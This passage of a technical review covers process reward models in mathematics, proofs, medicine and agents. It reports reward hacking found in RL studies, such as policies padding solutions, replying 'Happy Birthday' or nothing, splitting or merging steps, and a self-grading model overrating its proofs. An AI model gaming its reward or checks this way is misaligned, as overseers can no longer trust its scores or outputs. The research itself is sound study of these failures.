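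The scores also helped in training, raising accuracy by more than 7% over ORM rewards and requiring about a sixth as much data. But when the researchers rewarded steps by a strong prover's Q instead of its advantage, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. Jia and colleagues' argument against Q-function rewards predicts this padding.

Setlur and colleagues compute progress from final answers, so their method is outcome supervision applied to each step. They argue that step rewards should improve final accuracy, even if the model sometimes has to write trivial or incorrect steps to find the answer. Their results therefore support using step scores to guide a search, but not the view that people should judge whether each step is sound.

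### How more search can make answers worse

Selecting the highest score from a large pool of solutions also selects for the scorer's errors, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time, and 1% of its solutions are wrong but score higher than any correct one. If the scorer otherwise ranks solutions perfectly, best-of-8 picks a correct solution 92% of the time. Best-of-256 does so only 8% of the time, because 256 samples usually include at least one overrated solution. Majority voting would still do well, since about 128 of the 256 solutions are correct.

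*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measured it on GSM8K, and *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that in robot control, too, larger pools make it more likely that a candidate with an over-optimistic score is selected. But the decline can start very late. Lightman and colleagues' PRM was still extending its lead at 1,860 solutions.

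Beam search selects after every step, so the scorer's errors have more chances to affect the result. Snell and colleagues found that it sometimes produced solutions that ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, or that were only one or two steps long. Fluent writing can also mislead a PRM. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites a test in which fluent steps kept high scores after researchers corrupted their meaning.

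Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how many correct solutions a search throws away. They compared beam search with independent sampling by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, guidance from a PRM trained on rollout labels changed coverage by:

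| MATH difficulty level | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +8.5 points | −11.6 points |
| 2 | +18.9 points | −24.4 points |
| 3 | +12.1 points | −42.5 points |
| 4 | +13.5 points | −43.8 points |
| 5 (hardest) | +2.5 points | −37.8 points |

The beam search also sampled eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept, so it generated more text but still did worse at 32 solutions. Yu and colleagues studied searches guided by a value model and traced 77–89% of the failures to selection. In these cases, the search discarded a partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

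Coverage overstates the practical loss, because a user needs one chosen answer, and 32 independent solutions may include a correct one that no available method would pick. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured the accuracy of the chosen answer on 23 sets of problems. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the Qwen team's PRM of the same size:

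| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% |
| Best-of-8, using the PRM's last score | 72.7% |
| Beam search, better version | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| A perfect choice among 8 | 79.8% |

The differences between best-of-8 and these two search methods were not statistically significant, but the searches generated considerably more text. The PRM's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier, so step-by-step search relies on the scores where they are least reliable.

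Developers can reduce over-optimisation by relying less on the highest score. One way is weighted voting. Another is to choose a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen, although the robot-control study found that this gave only modest improvements. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* uses a PRM's estimate of its own reliability to decide when to stop sampling and which uncertain partial solutions to continue.

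### Do reasoning models still benefit?

Reasoning models can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again within one long trace, so they already do some of the searching themselves. Older PRMs add little to this. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested several scorers on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. With a budget of 256 solutions, its average accuracy on four high-school mathematics competitions was:

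| Scorer | Weighted voting | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority voting) | 39.7% | – |
| Qwen PRM | 39.8% | 40.2% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Value model trained on long traces | 43.2% | 45.7% |

The PRMs' gains over majority voting were small compared with the uncertainty in the voting results, which was more than a point. Neither PRM had been trained on traces this long. The researchers trained their own value model on 2.5 million rollouts from reasoning models, labelled by their final answers. This model didn't need a definition of a step. Guidance worked best in blocks of 4,096 tokens, many times longer than an ordinary step, and scoring added less than 1% to the computation.

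Search helped stronger policies less. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 50.5% to 56.4%, but a 14-billion-parameter model only from 59.6% to 61.0%. The researchers suggest that the larger model's traces were too different from those the value model had learned from. If so, developers would have to retrain the value model as their policies improve.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, tested a scorer for whole solutions on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. On AIME 2025, the model scored 51.9% with one attempt and 66.6% with majority voting over 32 attempts. Picking the solution the scorer rated highest of the 32 (best-of-N) did worse than voting, at 60.8%, but weighting the votes by the scores did better, at 68.8%. The scorer added only 2% to the computation and needed only the visible solution, so a developer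 could use it without grading the private trace.

A verifier that writes its own reasoning can judge better but costs far more. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give the cost of writing S solutions and checking each one V times as:

cost = S × (1 + λV)

λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. If a check is twice as long as a solution and the verifier makes 32 checks, each solution costs as much as 65 unchecked ones. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, the verifier needed four times as much computation as majority voting to match it on AIME 2025. With 16 times as much, it gained 2.5%. Such verifiers are therefore most useful when the budget is large enough that further votes no longer help, and on hard problems where the most common answer is often wrong.

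Montgomery and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared a reasoning verifier with a lightweight scorer. Checking 32 solutions once with the verifier took about 76 times as much computation as using the scorer, and more than writing the solutions. At moderate computing budgets, spending that computation on more solutions worked better.

Both of these verifiers judge whole solutions, whereas ThinkPRM analyses each step. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (*Process Reward Models That Think*, 2025) trained it on 1,000 analyses whose verdicts matched human step labels, using about 8,000 labels in all. It beat PRMs trained on roughly 700,000 labels, both at choosing among solutions and at guiding a search. Writing out the reasoning therefore greatly reduces the need for step labels, but it still takes a lot of compute because each analysis is typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

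A model can also use the same budget to write a single long trace. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that lengthening one trace used fewer tokens than majority voting to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. But voting was up to 1.6 times as fast because the model could write the solutions in parallel.

Research on voting has continued with newer models. For example, *Dual-Dimensional Consistency* (2026) weights votes from Qwen 3 models by confidence. But the equal-compute results above come from models that often failed on AIME. Leading models now rarely fail there, so a scorer can add little. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much a scorer would help leading models on harder problems.

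Step scores may help more outside competition mathematics. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a PRM choosing among eight solutions to logic problems averaged 61.5% with a Qwen model, against 54.0% for majority voting. It also reports a small lead for the PRM with a Llama model, 59.1% to 57.4%, but its seven voting scores for that model average 60.9%, which would put voting ahead.

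Voting also works only if a program can tell whether two answers match. Two correct proofs may have almost no sentences in common, so DeepSeekMath-V2 used a verifier instead of a vote to search for proofs.

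## What happens when a model is trained against step scores?

Ranking finished solutions with a process reward model (PRM) leaves the policy unchanged, but in RL the policy adapts to the scores, and over hundreds of updates it drifts towards whatever the PRM overrates. DeepSeek gave this as a reason for training R1 without a PRM. Other researchers have since shown in detail how this reward hacking happens, and have tried several ways of using step scores without depending on them entirely.

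### Adding up the scores

Ordinary RL maximises the sum of rewards, which is a poor way to combine step scores. If a PRM scores each step from 0 to 1, a solution with one wrong step and five trivial ones, such as restating the question, can get a higher total than a solution with three sound steps.

| Solution | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Five trivial steps and a wrong one | 5 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 4.6 | 0.1 |

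A policy trained on the sum learns to pad its solutions. A more accurate PRM wouldn't prevent this, because every score in the example is already reasonable. If the scores are noisy, their errors accumulate in the sum, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out.

The lowest score ranks the two solutions correctly, and developers often use it to rank finished solutions. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, brought the same rule into training with a method called PURE. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. To approximate this, they reweight the rewards:

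new reward for step i = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σ e^(−rⱼ/T), summed over all steps j

With T set to 0.1, the lowest score gets nearly all the weight. The new rewards add up to about 0.1 for the padded solution and 0.9 for the sound one, so standard RL code that sums rewards still works.

The researchers trained a PRM on OpenAI's human step labels and used it to train three small Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the original scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at update 25. By update 80, its average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before RL to about 30%.

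Besides padding, another cause was that this PRM could give wrong steps negative scores. In one example, a solution had three steps of planning followed by six steps of working, some of them wrong. Summing the scores made the planning more likely and the wrong working less likely, so the model learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

The minimum rule worked much better:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
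|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Final answers only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores, plus answers for 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Training with step scores also needed about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of final-answer training on MATH. But the largest gain in the table, from an average of 48.3% to 53.3% across five tests, comes almost entirely from the 2023 AMC competition, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average on the other four tests rose from 45.3% to 46.0%. Cheng and colleagues report results from the best saved version of each run, so the table doesn't show whether any run later collapsed.

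### "Happy Birthday"

The minimum rule delayed hacking but did not prevent it. In every run that used only step scores, the PRM's reward eventually rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. This happened at update 270 for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. Such a step contains no mistake, and a PRM that reads from left to right scores it without information about whether anything follows.

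Another hack came from the way the researchers calculated advantages. One version compared a solution's rewards with the average step reward of other solutions, which penalised solutions with more steps. The model began putting its whole solution into one enormous step, so the PRM no longer scored the reasoning step by step. The researchers fixed this by using a different baseline.

Checking the answers to 10% of the problems stopped the empty replies, which can never contain the right answer. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, one model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. These solutions passed both the answer check and the PRM, whose training data contained no such repetition, and training collapsed within five updates.

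*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a PRM by its effect on the policy it trains. These failures support this view, because a benchmark of ordinary solutions cannot show how a PRM will score text that policies write only after RL has changed them.

### Combining step scores with answer checks

The simplest combination is a weighted average:

reward = λ × (average step score) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0)

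Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, tested this rule and found that it did worse than final-answer rewards alone. The rule gives the whole solution one number, so sound early steps get the same credit as a later mistake.

Their own method uses the PRM only to find the first wrong step in a solution with a wrong answer. Text before that step gets a value of 0.5, and the rest gets 0. A solution with a right answer gets 1 throughout. The method then subtracts the average value for the group of solutions to the same problem. If all the solutions are wrong and the first mistake always comes halfway through, the average is 0.25. The first halves then get an advantage of +0.25 and the second halves get −0.25, whereas GRPO would provide no training signal from this group.

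Wrong solutions often begin with useful steps. In a sample of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and on average 34% of the steps came before it. The researchers then had the model continue from these correct openings on 30 AIME problems. On eight of them, the model had failed all 32 original attempts but succeeded at least once from an opening. These successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because 32 continuations from each of 32 openings gave the model up to 1,024 more attempts at each problem.

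Average accuracy on eight mathematics tests was:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Weighted average | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| First-error rule | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

The first-error rule adds only about 10% to the time per update. Its gains of 1.4 to 1.9 points are consistent but small, and Singh and colleagues gained as much on one model by changing the learning rate.

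Even this limited use of a PRM led to hacking. Liu and colleagues had told the model to number its steps, and it learned to split a large faulty step into many small ones, so that more of its text came before the first error. To remove most of the incentive, they stopped rewarding the last part of each sound opening. The rule would also give the full reward to right answers reached by bad reasoning, such as Tyrion's "2 days in a day", because the PRM checks only solutions with wrong answers.

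*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) restricts the PRM further. If some of the sampled answers to a problem are right and others wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO. The PRM is used only when every answer is wrong. Each step then gets the sum of its own score and all later scores, compared with the group average. Every answer was wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter model before training, and still on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

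Average accuracy across six tests rose from 24.8% with GRPO to 27.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The abstract reports gains of about 20% and 12%, which are averages of the relative gains on each test. Much of the 20% comes from AMC problems, where the smaller model's accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. A corrected version of GRPO reached 26.6% on the smaller model without step scores.

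Removing the restriction on the PRM lowered the smaller model's average to 21.7%, and training only on the product of the step scores gave an average of 10.0%. A second PRM, which had played no part in training, also scored the solutions. The model trained on the product scored 0.51 with its own PRM but only 0.03 with the second, a clear sign of reward hacking. VeriGate's model scored 0.20 and 0.14.

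Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if a habit shifts or rescales all the summed scores for a problem equally. The proof doesn't cover a habit that adds the same amount to each step's individual score, because this raises the sums more for early steps and in longer solutions. Training could therefore still reward padding on problems where the PRM determines the advantages.

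### Updating or replacing the PRM

A PRM trained before RL has seen only the kind of solutions that earlier models wrote. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, address this with PRIME, which keeps training the PRM alongside the policy. They use an implicit PRM, which derives a score for every token from two language models' probabilities and needs only final-answer labels. The answer checks that RL already performs therefore supply all the data for updating it. The policy's advantage has two parts:

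advantage at token t = (sum of PRM rewards from t onwards, each minus a baseline) + (answer reward − average answer reward of the other solutions)

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming tests after 240 updates, compared with 36.9% when trained with final-answer rewards alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the updates, but each update took 28% longer, so it took about half the time overall.

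Updating the PRM made a large difference. A frozen PRM became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the policy changed, while updated PRMs got better at it. Starting the PRM as a copy of the initial policy worked better than first training it on 500,000 extra examples.

Although PRIME rewards each token, it is still outcome supervision. Its gains probably don't come from judging steps accurately, because implicit PRMs are poor at locating wrong steps in ProcessBench solutions. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) also cites evidence that implicit rewards may generalize less well to unfamiliar data than explicit ones.

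VinePPO (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces the value network in PPO, an older RL algorithm, with measured success rates. PPO trains this network to predict success from each point in a solution, but in the paper's tests it was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. VinePPO instead sampled nine rollouts from each point and used the change in success rate across a step as that step's advantage. The policy has no learned step scorer to exploit, because its current version always generates the rollouts and a program checks their answers.

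VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and other outcome-only methods on both GSM8K and MATH. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time, although each update took up to five times as long. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it took two-thirds of the time, with updates up to twice as long. But the accuracy comparison with GRPO used the same number of training solutions for both methods and didn't count VinePPO's extra rollouts. When Singh and colleagues counted the extra rollouts for a similar method, GRPO did better.

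### Grading proofs at scale

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, is the most prominent case of a developer training a model on judgements of its reasoning. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems that ask for proofs, and experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0. A verifier learned to write an analysis of each proof and predict its score. Its reward was at first:

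verifier reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

The format term is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. Suppose a proof leaves out a minor case and deserves 0.5. A verifier that predicts 0.5 gets the full reward even if it overlooks the missing case and marks a correct calculation as wrong. The reward trains the verifier to predict scores but doesn't directly train it to find real faults. This matters because the proof-writing model uses the verifier's criticisms to revise its work.

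DeepSeek addressed this by training a second model, the meta-verifier, to grade the verifier's analyses, using experts' scores for a sample of them. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's quality score, so the verifier could lose its whole reward for inventing a fault. This raised the analyses' quality score from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier assigned those scores too, so independent ratings by experts would have been stronger evidence.

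In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a verifier only for a correct verdict of valid or invalid, which a random guess gets right half the time. Some rewarded analyses were full of repetition and abrupt conclusions, and within five to ten further training updates such text could dominate the verifier's output. They added a language model that cancels the reward for malformed analyses. With this and other changes, their largest verifier's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. The check covers only writing quality, so a fluent analysis that invents a fault would pass it.

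DeepSeek's proof-writing model had a weakness of its own. When it judged its own proofs, it tended to declare them correct even if the verifier could easily find errors. The researchers therefore had it follow each proof with an assessment, and rewarded both:

reward = format × [ 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × quality of the assessment ]

The proof score comes from the verifier. If the format is right and the assessment is otherwise perfect, the possible rewards include:

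| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model gets some reward for admitting that a proof has failed but far more for a good proof, so its best strategy is to find and fix any faults before finishing.

As the model's proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training data. Shao and colleagues generated many analyses of each new proof and had the system check every reported fault several times. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no fault held up, it got a perfect score of 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. Like the continual updates to PRIME's PRM, it keeps DeepSeek's verifier up to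 date as the model improves. But if the verifier consistently misses a certain kind of error, a proof whose only errors are of that kind gets a perfect score, and the verifier is then trained on its own mistake. DeepSeek reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgements.

For the hardest contests, the system started with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 analyses of each proof. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 analyses. On the 2024 Putnam competition, it solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and the last with minor errors, scoring 118 out of 120. Experts graded the proofs, so the result doesn't depend on the verifier's own scores. But DeepSeek didn't test an otherwise identical model trained on final answers with the same amount of search, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the reward.

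### Proofs as a meeting point

DeepSeek's verifier gives each proof one score at the end, as in outcome supervision, but bases that score on whether the steps are sound, as in process supervision. It can do both because the reasoning in a proof is the result being judged. With only this score, GRPO gives every part of a flawed proof the same credit, whereas step labels would let it credit sound steps separately from flawed ones.

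A proof checker such as Lean combines the two kinds of supervision in the same way, but with certainty. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at its core checks that every inference follows from the rules, and the system reports where a proof fails. A reward of 1 for an accepted proof is an outcome reward that a program can compute, but a lucky guess or a fluent but wrong argument would not receive it.

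The guarantee covers only the formal statement. If someone translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, a model can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Lean also accepts valid steps that are pointless or impossible for a person to follow, so it doesn't ensure the legibility that some people want from process supervision. And much of what people want AI to reason about, such as government policy, has no formal version to check.

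### Finding wrong steps without step labels

A verifier can learn to find wrong steps even if its reward depends only on its verdict on the whole solution. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, introduced TIPS. The verifier reads a solution, writes an analysis, marks each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the solution succeeds. Only the last prediction affects the reward. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM, which used step labels, scored 78.3.

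The researchers explain this with a lower bound on how much the analysis reveals about which steps are correct:

information about the steps ≥ H(outcome) − H(error) − H(outcome, given the steps)

H is uncertainty measured in bits. The first term is how uncertain the outcome is before the verifier writes anything. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verifier's error rate. The third is how uncertain the outcome would be to someone who already knew which steps were correct. For example, if half the solutions succeed and nothing indicates which ones, the first term is 1 bit. If the verifier is wrong 5% of the time, the second is 0.29 bits. If the third is 0.1 bits, the analysis must contain at least 0.61 bits of information about the steps.

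The method therefore works only if the verifier learns to predict outcomes well, cannot use a shortcut to do so, and correct steps nearly determine success. The last condition holds better in mathematics than in agents' tasks, where the gains were smaller. The verifier must also write out its reasoning. When another Qwen model labeled steps without writing an analysis, its ProcessBench score rose by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

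A weak starting model can get better at predicting outcomes while getting worse at locating errors. This happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose outcome predictions improved quickly but whose ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. A version that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's output improved at both. DeepSeek's first verifier had a problem similar to the weaker model's, in that it could reach the right verdict for invented reasons. To limit the decline without using step labels, the researchers suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the analyses start to get shorter.

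## Does step supervision carry over to code, science and agents?

Most experiments on step supervision use mathematics, where unsound steps rarely lead to right answers. Uesato and colleagues expected process and outcome supervision to differ more in other subjects, where a bad step such as manipulating a user can raise the score.

Steps outside mathematics are often actions, and some of them are hard to undo:

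| Task | A typical step | Check on the result | Can the model undo a step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A line of working | Answer key | Yes |
| Software | Reading a file, editing code or running a command | Tests | Usually, from a saved copy |
| Web browsing | Clicking, scrolling or typing | Final state of the website | Sometimes |
| Medical questions | A search, or a claim with its source | Answer key, if there is one | Yes, until someone acts on the answer |

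An agent that clicks the wrong button can often go back, so a poor action may do no harm. A useful action can also seem to lead away from the goal, as when the agent leaves a page to log in before commenting on it. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AgentPRM* that actions have no clear-cut correctness, and that a process reward model (PRM) should judge how much closer each action brings the agent to its goal.

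Other actions are permanent. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that makes eight attempts to book a non-refundable plane ticket. Picking the best attempt afterwards doesn't help if the agent has already paid for all eight, so the choice has to come before each action.

### Questions about research papers

In 2023, Reppert and colleagues at Ought tried process supervision on scientific papers, building programs that split a question into small tasks for a language model. The first version picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it. The developers ran it on papers with known answers, inspected the steps of failed attempts, redesigned the faulty ones and repeated the process. They used the feedback to improve the program, not to train a policy with step rewards.

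Inspecting the steps helped them find the cause of errors. One task was to report how well the participants in a medical trial had kept to their treatment. In 80% of its errors, the first program wrongly answered that the paper didn't mention this. In every one of these 51 cases, it had picked a paragraph that didn't contain the answer. Accuracy on papers held back for testing rose on all the tasks:

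| Task | First program | Final program | Answers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

The last row is the best evidence that the approach generalises, because the developers had designed that program for medical trials. But the tests were small, and some of the careful design was unnecessary. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" identified placebo trials 94% of the time, though it described the placebo correctly in only 10% of cases. The developers had also built in their own method of listing the groups in a trial and looking for a placebo group, but this part of the program contributed almost nothing.

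The developers knew the right answers throughout, so the work doesn't show that people can supervise steps when nobody knows the answer. Reppert and colleagues also expected that, without better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

### Medical evidence and guidelines

Later medical studies use step scores as training rewards. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that a step relying on a source must be checked both for valid reasoning and for support from that source.

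Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, trained small Qwen models to search for evidence and then answer medical questions. They worked with clinicians to write yes-or-no criteria for asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the conclusion. A language model graded each step on the criteria that applied to it. Training combined these grades with the usual GRPO advantage:

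advantage of a step = advantage from the final answer + 0.05 × advantage from the criteria

The second advantage compares a step with others that the model took in similar situations. Average accuracy on seven medical tests was:

| Reward | 1.7B model | 4B model | 1.7B, after imitation | 4B, after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 38.6% | 52.5% | 41.0% | 54.2% |
| Final answers only | 41.0% | 56.5% | 46.0% | 57.4% |
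| Answers, plus one process score per attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% | 43.8% | 57.1% |
| Answers, plus a score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% | 47.1% | 59.5% |

The models in the last two columns first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's successful attempts. Adding step scores to final-answer training then gained them only one or two points, compared with five to seven for models that skipped imitation. Part of the benefit of step scores may come from teaching habits that models can also learn from good examples. Giving the whole attempt a single process score helped very little, and it hurt the models that had learned by imitation.

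Step scores didn't help on every test. On a set of health questions, the 4B model trained without imitation scored 63.5% with step scores and 66.1% with final-answer rewards. After training with step scores, its steps met far more of the criteria for finding evidence, but it still did badly on reviewing its conclusions.

Clinical guidelines are another source of step labels, since they specify which findings should lead to which decisions. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, identify two difficulties. Several valid paths can lead to the same decision, so comparing the model's path with a single reference path penalises good alternatives. A path can also follow the guideline yet reach the wrong answer for a particular patient.

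Their method, GUIDER, samples several plausible paths and gives more weight to those that cover more of the guideline's reference path. It then measures how closely the model's own path agrees with them:

reward = 1 + λ × agreement, if the answer is right; otherwise 0

A model trained this way scored 82.5 for accuracy and 73.5 for following guidelines on a cancer-care test, both about three points above the best other clinical RL method. But GUIDER measures agreement by counting shared words, so a recommendation and its opposite can look almost identical. A right answer reached by a bad path also earns the basic reward of 1.

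### Estimating step rewards for agents

Agents may take dozens of actions before they receive a reward. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, notes that a single final reward gives a sparser and noisier signal about each step as tasks get longer. Most agent PRMs try to fix this by predicting how likely the agent is to succeed from each step, so they apply outcome supervision to steps.

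Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, used repeated attempts at ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The method has three stages:

1. Run the policy many times on each task. For every action in every situation, average the final rewards of the attempts that included it.
2. Train a PRM to predict these averages.
3. Train the policy to choose actions that the PRM scores highly, then start again with the new policy.

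Three rounds of training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 64.9% to 88.1%. GPT-4o reached 65.7% with the same prompt and no training. Repeating the cycle was important because the policy learned to exploit each PRM. In one long run, success fell from 82% to 70% while the PRM's scores kept rising. The main comparison doesn't include a policy trained on final rewards alone, so it doesn't show how much the PRM contributed.

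Xi and colleagues needed fewer attempts because they used the PRM's own scores for later steps to improve its score for an earlier one. This is called temporal-difference learning. Leaving out discounting, the target for a step is:

target = previous step's score + δ₁ + λδ₂ + λ²δ₃ + …

δ₁ is the change in score at this step, δ₂ is the change at the next one, and so on up to the final result. Suppose the PRM gives three steps 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and a fourth step completes the task, for a result of 1. With λ set to 0.95, as in the paper, the target for the second step is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.95² × 0.3, or about 0.96. If λ were 0, the target would stay at 0.5. A higher λ puts more trust in the result and less in the PRM's existing guesses.

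They tested the PRM on a simulated online shop (WebShop), a grid world (BabyAI) and a game about crafting items (TextCraft). A 3-billion-parameter policy used beam search, keeping eight partial attempts and trying eight actions from each:

| Scorer | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, policy trained on demonstrations | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
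| PRM trained on rollouts | 70.5 | 88.3 | – |
| PRM trained by temporal differences | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The rollout labels also took 1.9 times as much generated text on WebShop and 2.8 times as much on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues describe their PRM as more than eight times as compute-efficient as the alternatives, but they were comparing reward models that choose among finished attempts, not step rewards with outcome-only training. The tasks were also short, at most 6 turns in WebShop and 20 in the other two. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) argues that estimating each step from rollouts is unreliable and becomes infeasible on long, complex tasks.

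Some newer methods assign credit to individual steps using the attempts that training already produces. *SALT* (2025) compares steps across parallel attempts at the same task. *AttnSR* (2026) divides credit among steps according to the model's attention, a measure of how strongly each part of a text draws on earlier parts. It adds these step rewards to the outcome reward.

### Written criteria where no checker exists

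A rubric falls between an automatic check and an open-ended judgement. It replaces a broad question, such as whether an agent is making progress, with narrower ones that a language model can answer more consistently. Developers can apply a rubric to a finished result or, as in FaithMed, to each step.

Kim and colleagues' PRM, Web-Shepherd, writes its own rubric for each web task: a checklist of subgoals, such as finding a product and filtering the results. When the agent proposes an action, the PRM writes feedback and estimates whether each item is done, in progress or not done. Its score is the average over the L items:

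score = (1/L) × Σ [ P(done) + 0.5 × P(in progress) ]

If two of four items are certainly done, one is in progress and one is not done, the score is 0.625. The researchers trained the PRM on about 40,000 comparisons between an expert's action and a rejected alternative.

At each step, the agent proposed five actions and carried out the one with the highest score. The PRM therefore judged actions before they had any effect, which would suit an agent that buys plane tickets. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, success rates on 165 web tasks were:

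| Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a checklist | 24.2% |
| Web-Shepherd (8B) | 34.5% |

Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini was such a poor judge that its feedback made the agent worse. Adding the checklist reversed that loss, but the large improvement came from Web-Shepherd, a specially trained judge. Web-Shepherd also cost about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini. Kim and colleagues estimate that this kind of tree search with GPT-4o would cost about $14,000 over a set of 812 web tasks.

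Web-Shepherd's errors show some limits of rubrics. It sometimes listed a filter that the website didn't have, or gave a low score to scrolling that would have revealed the information the agent needed. The researchers left its use as a training reward for later work. A policy trained against it could learn to exploit these errors. *C-MIG* (2026), a paper on clinical diagnosis, says that rewards from a stronger model's judgements are limited by that model's competence. A rubric can't supply medical knowledge that the judge lacks, though it can make the judge more consistent.

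### Software and equal compute

Software agents have a better checker, because a program can run their code. A unit test runs part of the code on an input and checks that it behaves as expected. During an attempt, the agent can run tests and read the error messages, which researchers call execution feedback. The reward usually depends on whether the finished code passes a separate set of tests, so it is an outcome reward. *SWE-RM* (2025) also uses an outcome reward, but replaces these final tests with a model that reads the whole attempt and estimates the probability that it solved the problem.

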